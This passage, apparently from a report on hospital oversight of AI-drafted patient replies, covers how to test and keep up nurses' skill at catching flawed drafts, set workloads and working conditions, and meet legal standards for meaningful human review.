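The quarterly minimum takes five hours at two minutes a draft. During this time, the checking software can hide its verdict until the nurse has decided, then show it to her before the draft is sent, so patients keep its protection. She gets practice and immediate feedback, and the hospital gets a record of what she catches on her own.

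Fifty of the 150 drafts could be planted, half of them flawed. Over a year, the nurse would then judge 100 flawed and 100 sound drafts with known answers, which gives a standard error for d′ of about 0.27 near the pass mark. The hospital already plants drafts in her queue and can use those. Counting planted drafts as well as hours makes sense because a nurse could otherwise meet the minimum by checking 150 routine replies about opening times.

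The annual test is better at detecting a sudden large drop in a reviewer's skill than a gradual decline. Near the pass mark, a d′ score from one sitting has a standard error of about 0.32, so the difference between two sittings has a standard error of about 0.45. One nurse's d′ would have to fall by about 0.9 before the hospital could be fairly sure that she had got worse. For 40 reviewers, the standard error of the average change is about 0.07, so an average fall of 0.15 would be detectable if the two tests were equally hard. The hospital can therefore learn fairly quickly whether its reviewers as a group are losing skill, even when it can't tell which ones.

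Borderline scores and retakes can follow the same rules as at first certification. A nurse who fails stops approving replies alone until she passes. A nurse who has only missed her quarterly minimum, perhaps because of parental leave, needs just the 150 supervised drafts, some of which contain seeded errors.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. The hospital needs both results because a nurse could keep her unaided skill and still come to trust the checker too much. If several years of unaided tests show no decline, the hospital can reduce the quarterly minimum.

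### Retiring old drafts and adding new ones

A test built from an older model's drafts may contain misspelled drug names that the current model never produces, but few of the subtle omissions that it does make. Candidates may also learn to recognise test drafts by their dated style.

To find out which cases are out of date, the hospital can keep the patient message and record behind each one. When the supplier changes the model, the hospital can run the same messages through the new version several times and see which errors recur. It should also have two clinicians check a random sample of the new model's ordinary drafts, because old messages won't reveal new kinds of error. If one draft in 50 is flawed, a sample of 500 would contain about ten flawed drafts, enough to suggest what to look for but too few to estimate how common each kind of error is. Reviewers' flags and patients' complaints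 can supply more examples.

The hospital should remove a draft from the test as soon as a change in medical guidance changes its correct answer. For other drafts, past candidates' results can help the hospital decide which to replace. Suppose 60% of 40 candidates caught a flaw last year and 85% of another 40 caught it this year, while results on the other drafts barely changed. So large a jump would rarely happen by chance, so the draft has probably leaked. The hospital should also replace flaws that good reviewers catch no more often than poor ones, and flaws that nearly everyone catches, which caused the ceiling effect in the airport data.

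Test writers shouldn't drop an error just because the current model has stopped making it, though, since the next update could bring it back. A few life-threatening errors of this kind are worth keeping, perhaps in newly written drafts.

New drafts can first appear in the test without counting towards the score. After 40 candidates have judged them, the hospital will know roughly how hard they are and may have found some that are ambiguous. Replacing a third of the 600 drafts each year would take about 200 hours of clinicians' time, or $20,000, and the annual test takes another $20,000 of reviewers' time. Renewal would therefore cost about $1,000 a year for each of 40 reviewers, or $550 if ten hospitals shared the new drafts and their cost.

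### Keeping scores comparable

If scores fall after the hospital changes the drafts, it needs to know whether the reviewers got worse or the test got harder. It can find out by reusing some old drafts, but no reviewer should see the same draft twice. To avoid this, the hospital can make two sets of repeat drafts and randomly divide its reviewers into two groups. Each group judges one set this year and the other set next year.

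Suppose reviewers average a d′ of 3.0 on the repeat drafts in both years. On the other drafts, which are replaced in the second year, they average 3.0 in the first year and 2.7 in the second. Their skill apparently hasn't changed, so the new drafts are harder by about 0.3. Ordinary equating would lower the pass mark by the same amount, from 2.93 to 2.63.

Lowering the pass mark for a harder test is fair if the hospital happened to pick harder drafts, but it is a mistake if the new model's errors are harder to spot. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.63 catches 84% of flaws instead of 90%, so a lower mark would let more flaws reach patients. The hospital should therefore equate two test versions built from the same model's drafts, but keep the pass mark unchanged when the model's errors have become harder to spot.

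The repeat drafts are still useful in that case, because they show that the reviewers haven't become careless. But the drafts will eventually leak, which could hide a real loss of skill, so the hospital should also replace some of them every year.

### Where new reviewers come from

Today's reviewers learned to answer patients by writing replies themselves. A nurse who starts work next year may never write one from scratch, and it isn't clear how she will learn what a good reply contains.

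*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI help affects learning. The researchers gave 52 software developers, most of them junior, two programming tasks using Trio, a set of Python tools that none of them knew. They randomly chose who could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

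The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, which is the part of programming closest to reviewing. Anthropic, which ran the study, suggests that people without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. The company sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, and nobody knows whether the gap would last. The study also tested people who were learning something new, so it is weak evidence on whether experienced reviewers forget what they know.

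How people used the assistant may matter as well. Seven developers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and because the developers chose their own approach, the ones who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer and older cohorts of learners practise differently, in a way consistent with AI use, but it doesn't establish that AI is the cause. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later results from doctors who trained in colonoscopy with AI, though they studied only six doctors. The results may differ from those in programming because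 a trainee with AI still carries out the whole examination and the marks on the screen show her what she overlooked, whereas a developer who hands over the coding does none of the work that the quiz tests.

This suggests letting trainees use AI after they have tried the task themselves. A new nurse could write her own reply, then compare it with the AI's draft and explain the differences to a supervisor. She would see what each reply left out. At five replies a day, she would write about 300 in three months. Levartovsky and Kopylov, whose letter appeared alongside van de Sande and colleagues' letter, similarly propose periodic sessions without AI and structured assessments of competence for doctors learning colonoscopy.

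Training like this has to start before the hospital needs the reviewers. If four of its 40 reviewers leave each year and a new one takes a year to train, the hospital needs at least four people in training at any time, and more if some will fail the test. A hospital could avoid the cost of training by hiring reviewers trained elsewhere, but if every hospital did this, there would soon be nobody to hire. Hospitals that share the cost of a test could also share the cost of training.

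## Working conditions that let a certified reviewer's judgement count

Practice and regular tests can keep a nurse good at spotting flawed drafts, but her employer decides whether she can use that skill. Suppose a certified nurse has 20 seconds to check each draft reply, can't open the patient's medication list, and gets a call from her manager whenever she rejects more drafts than her colleagues. She will probably approve almost everything, and her certificate will make those approvals look more trustworthy than they are.

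Between 2016 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency compared people's tax records with the income they had reported, and often sent a debt notice when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and in theory had the power and understanding to stop a wrong one, but many passed them on without a proper review. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, attributes this partly to performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

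### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can reliably reduce the risks of an AI system only if she meets four conditions. She must be able to change what happens (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be able to decide on an action and carry it out (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The table applies these conditions to the hospital and adds points from two later papers.

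| Condition | A nurse who lacks it | Gaube and colleagues | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Can't see the medication list | Information must arrive in time and not lie scattered across systems | Some outputs make sense only to an expert in the field |
| Power to intervene | Rejects a draft, which returns to the queue for a colleague to approve | She needs permission to act, and acting mustn't take too much time or effort | The system must give her a working way to override it |
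| Self-control | Is too tired to concentrate | People are poor at long periods of passive monitoring | Calls this condition "agency" and stresses freedom to override |
| Fitting intentions | Mainly wants to empty the inbox by five o'clock | Targets may reward quick acceptance | Pressure over time, cost or profit can distort intentions |

Sterz and colleagues do not include competence among their four conditions. They think an incompetent person is unlikely to meet the conditions, but a competent one may still lack the power or time to act. A detection test therefore covers only part of what the hospital needs. Sterz and colleagues drew the conditions from philosophical and psychological argument and did not test them in an experiment. The conditions are most useful as a checklist for employers.

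### Time and volume

The best recent figures on reviewers' workload come from programming. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. They had records of 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

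| Share of changes with | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. People seem to have done as much detailed reviewing as before, but it covered a smaller share of the work. If the percentages and the volume start from the same baseline, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

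This may have done little harm. A reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But the automated reviews may have caught what people missed, and He and colleagues note that counting reversals misses many defects. They studied only one company, and it was unusually keen on AI. Mistakes are also harder to undo in a hospital than in software, because a patient may already have taken the ibuprofen.

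Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported more pressure to review quickly than before, and linked the size and number of AI-assisted changes to shallow or missed reviews. However, they also reported seeing repetitive mistakes less often. These are impressions, not counts of errors, but they are consistent with the company's records.

The hospital's nurse reviews 40 drafts a day at two minutes each, or 80 minutes in all. Suppose her load doubles to 80 drafts but she still has only 80 minutes. If she reads half the drafts properly and approves the rest unread, she will catch 90% of the flaws in the first half, as the hospital's standard requires, and none in the second. Her overall hit rate will be 45%, although her skill hasn't changed.

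The hospital can avoid this by limiting the number of drafts per nurse. It can also decide in advance which work may go out without human review, as He and colleagues recommend. Replies about opening hours are an obvious candidate, but the hospital should still check a random sample, because a message about an appointment may also mention chest pain. Whatever it chooses is likely to be safer than leaving a rushed nurse to decide which drafts to skip.

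The EDPS points out that the time a reviewer needs depends on the decision. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. The hospital could give reviewers similar planted drafts with limits of one, two and four minutes, and see where the hit rate stops rising.

### Seeing the patient before the draft

A reviewer who reads the AI's draft first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers could make up their own minds before they see the AI's answer. They cite research in which making people think about a case first partly reduced the AI's influence, though people liked the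 system less.

If nurses wrote a full reply first, the hospital would lose the time that the tool saves. A quicker option is to show the nurse the message and the record, and ask her to note what the reply must mention before she sees the draft. For the man whose heartburn comes on when he climbs stairs, she might write "heart?" before a confidently worded paragraph about antacids could reassure her. The hospital could try this with a random half of its planted drafts and compare the hit rates of the two halves.

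It should also put the medication list, allergies and recent test results beside the draft. An AI-generated explanation is a poor substitute. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of an AI system. Their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

### Freedom to reject a draft

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

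Paperwork can have the same effect without a ban. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they doubt they could justify changing it. This is a hypothesis, and they also note that having to explain a decision can make people more attentive. The hospital could ask reviewers to write one line explaining each rejection and each approval in a random sample, so that approving isn't always less trouble.

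Reviewers also notice what their employer wants. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from an unfair one. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Nurses may respond more to praise for a cleared inbox than to a policy about being careful. The hospital shouldn't rate reviewers by how many drafts they clear, and somebody other than the inbox manager should settle disputes about rejected drafts.

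### A second reader for the riskiest messages

The EDPS also recommends having a second person check critical decisions. Suppose two readers each catch 70% of flawed drafts and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. If they judge each draft separately and their mistakes are unrelated, holding back every draft that either one flags will stop 91% of flawed drafts and 19% of sound ones. If the second reader instead sees the first reader's decision and simply trusts it, the hospital pays for two readings but still catches only 70% of flawed drafts.

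Having two people read separately is therefore worthwhile for messages where an error could kill. If these messages make up a tenth of the queue, the second readings add about eight minutes to the 80 minutes it takes to read 40 drafts. The hospital also has to name the person who decides when the two readers disagree. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be so diffuse that neither overseer would feel responsible.

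### Whether a certificate shifts the blame

Some critics doubt that better working conditions are enough. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, analysed 41 policy documents and published a critique of human oversight rules in 2022. As Sterz and colleagues summarise his critique, there is little evidence that people and AI systems reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. People accept wrong outputs and override right ones, and remedies such as training have had inconsistent effects. Requiring human review may therefore make a flawed system look acceptable without making it safe.

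When such a system fails, the human reviewer can end up taking the blame for the technology and the organisation behind it. In 2019, M. C. Elish named this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The EDPS gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was at fault because she had been watching a television show, but US investigators also found that Uber's system did not do enough to make sure she was watching the road.

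A certificate could make this problem worse. After a patient is harmed, the hospital can say a qualified reviewer approved the reply. Yet even a nurse who catches 90% of the 200 flawed drafts in her yearly queue will miss 20. If an update triples the tool's error rate, she will miss 60 even if she still catches 90%. The hospital may also be slower to fix the tool if it believes certified staff will catch the errors.

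Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. This partly defends the nurse, who had 20 seconds and no access to the record, and so lacked at least one of these. The managers who set up her job could have changed it. Sterz and colleagues warn that legal responsibility may work differently, so this argument might not help her in court.

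A certificate can also give a reviewer standing to refuse a heavier workload. It could state the conditions under which she passed, such as two minutes per draft with the patient's record open. If the hospital then doubles her workload, she can point out that nobody has shown she meets the standard at that speed, whereas an uncertified nurse would have only her own opinion. This protection is weak if the hospital can give the work to someone else, so the certifying body should require employers to accept the stated conditions before they advertise that their reviewers are certified.

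The test could also provide evidence that critics such as Green want, showing whether people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it. Before the hospital adopts a drafting tool, its certified reviewers could check planted drafts at the speed and on the screens they would have at work. If they miss too many, the hospital shouldn't count on them as its safeguard. A certificate that describes only the person will probably add to the problem Elish identified, but one that also sets working conditions could reduce it.

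### How the law recognises a rubber stamp

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

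Courts have looked beyond whether a person was formally involved in a decision. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate certain drivers was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Fines can also be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

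Britain uses a similar test but has loosened the rule around it. The draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be actively and genuinely involved, be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority to change it. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the regulator looked at more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

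A 2025 change in the law lets British organisations fully automate more decisions, but Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* notes an exception for special category data, which includes health data. A hospital therefore has less freedom than a recruiter. The details may still change. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to publish final guidance in summer 2026 and a statutory code in 2027. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the code was still forthcoming in November.

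Many replies to patients, such as a message about opening hours, won't count as significant decisions, but one that denies a patient an appointment might. Where the rules do apply, a certificate would help the hospital show that its reviewer is competent, but the hospital would still have to show that she had real authority and looked at the evidence. None of these tests sets a required hit rate. The EDPS recommends caution, though it says its paper isn't legal interpretation. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it says, their employer should treat the system as though it were deciding alone and apply effective oversight.

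### Warning signs the hospital can measure

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about the officers' independence. The percentage alone isn't enough to answer those questions. By rejecting the other 5% of recommendations, the officers could have corrected every mistake if the system was right 95% of the time, but at most a quarter of its mistakes if it was right 80% of the time.

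Three reviewers at the hospital could also have the same rejection rate but very different skill. The table assumes that 20 of 1,000 drafts are flawed. A draft counts as rejected if the reviewer sends it back or corrects its content, but not if she only changes the style.

| Reviewer | Flawed drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 20 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 2% |
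| Catches half the flaws | 10 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 2% |
| Rejects drafts at random | Usually none | About 20 of 980 | 2% |

The rejection rate tells the hospital more when it is below the tool's known error rate. Every flaw that a reviewer catches adds to her rejections, so:

Highest possible hit rate = rejection rate / error rate

A nurse who rejects 0.5% of drafts when 2% are flawed can be catching at most 25% of the flawed ones. To calculate this limit, the hospital needs a good estimate of the error rate. If it found ten flawed drafts in a random sample of 500, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 3.6%, which puts the limit between 14% and 50%. Even 50% is far below the 90% that the hospital requires.

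A nurse who approves many 150-word drafts in under 15 seconds each is not reading them in full. At 240 words a minute, reading one takes nearly 40 seconds, and checking the record takes longer. Long review times are much weaker evidence of careful reading, because she may have left a draft open while she answered the phone. If the hospital set a minimum review time as a target, nurses could meet it by leaving drafts open.

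Planted errors measure the hit rate directly. A nurse who normally catches 90% would catch 15 or fewer of 25 planted flaws less than once in 10,000 tries, so a result that low would be a clear sign that something had changed. To find out what, the hospital can compare her with her colleagues. Suppose the averages for the whole team change like this after a new clinic joins the message service:

| Team average | Before | After |
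|---|---|---|
| Drafts per nurse per day | 40 | 80 |
| Clinical drafts approved in under 15 seconds | 5% | 30% |
| Rejection rate, with 2% of drafts flawed | 3% | 1.3% |
| Planted flaws caught | 88% | 55% |

If one nurse had these results while her colleagues' stayed the same, the hospital should talk to her and perhaps retest her. When the whole team's results fall as its workload doubles, the workload is the likely cause, and the hospital should shorten the queue before sending anyone for retraining.
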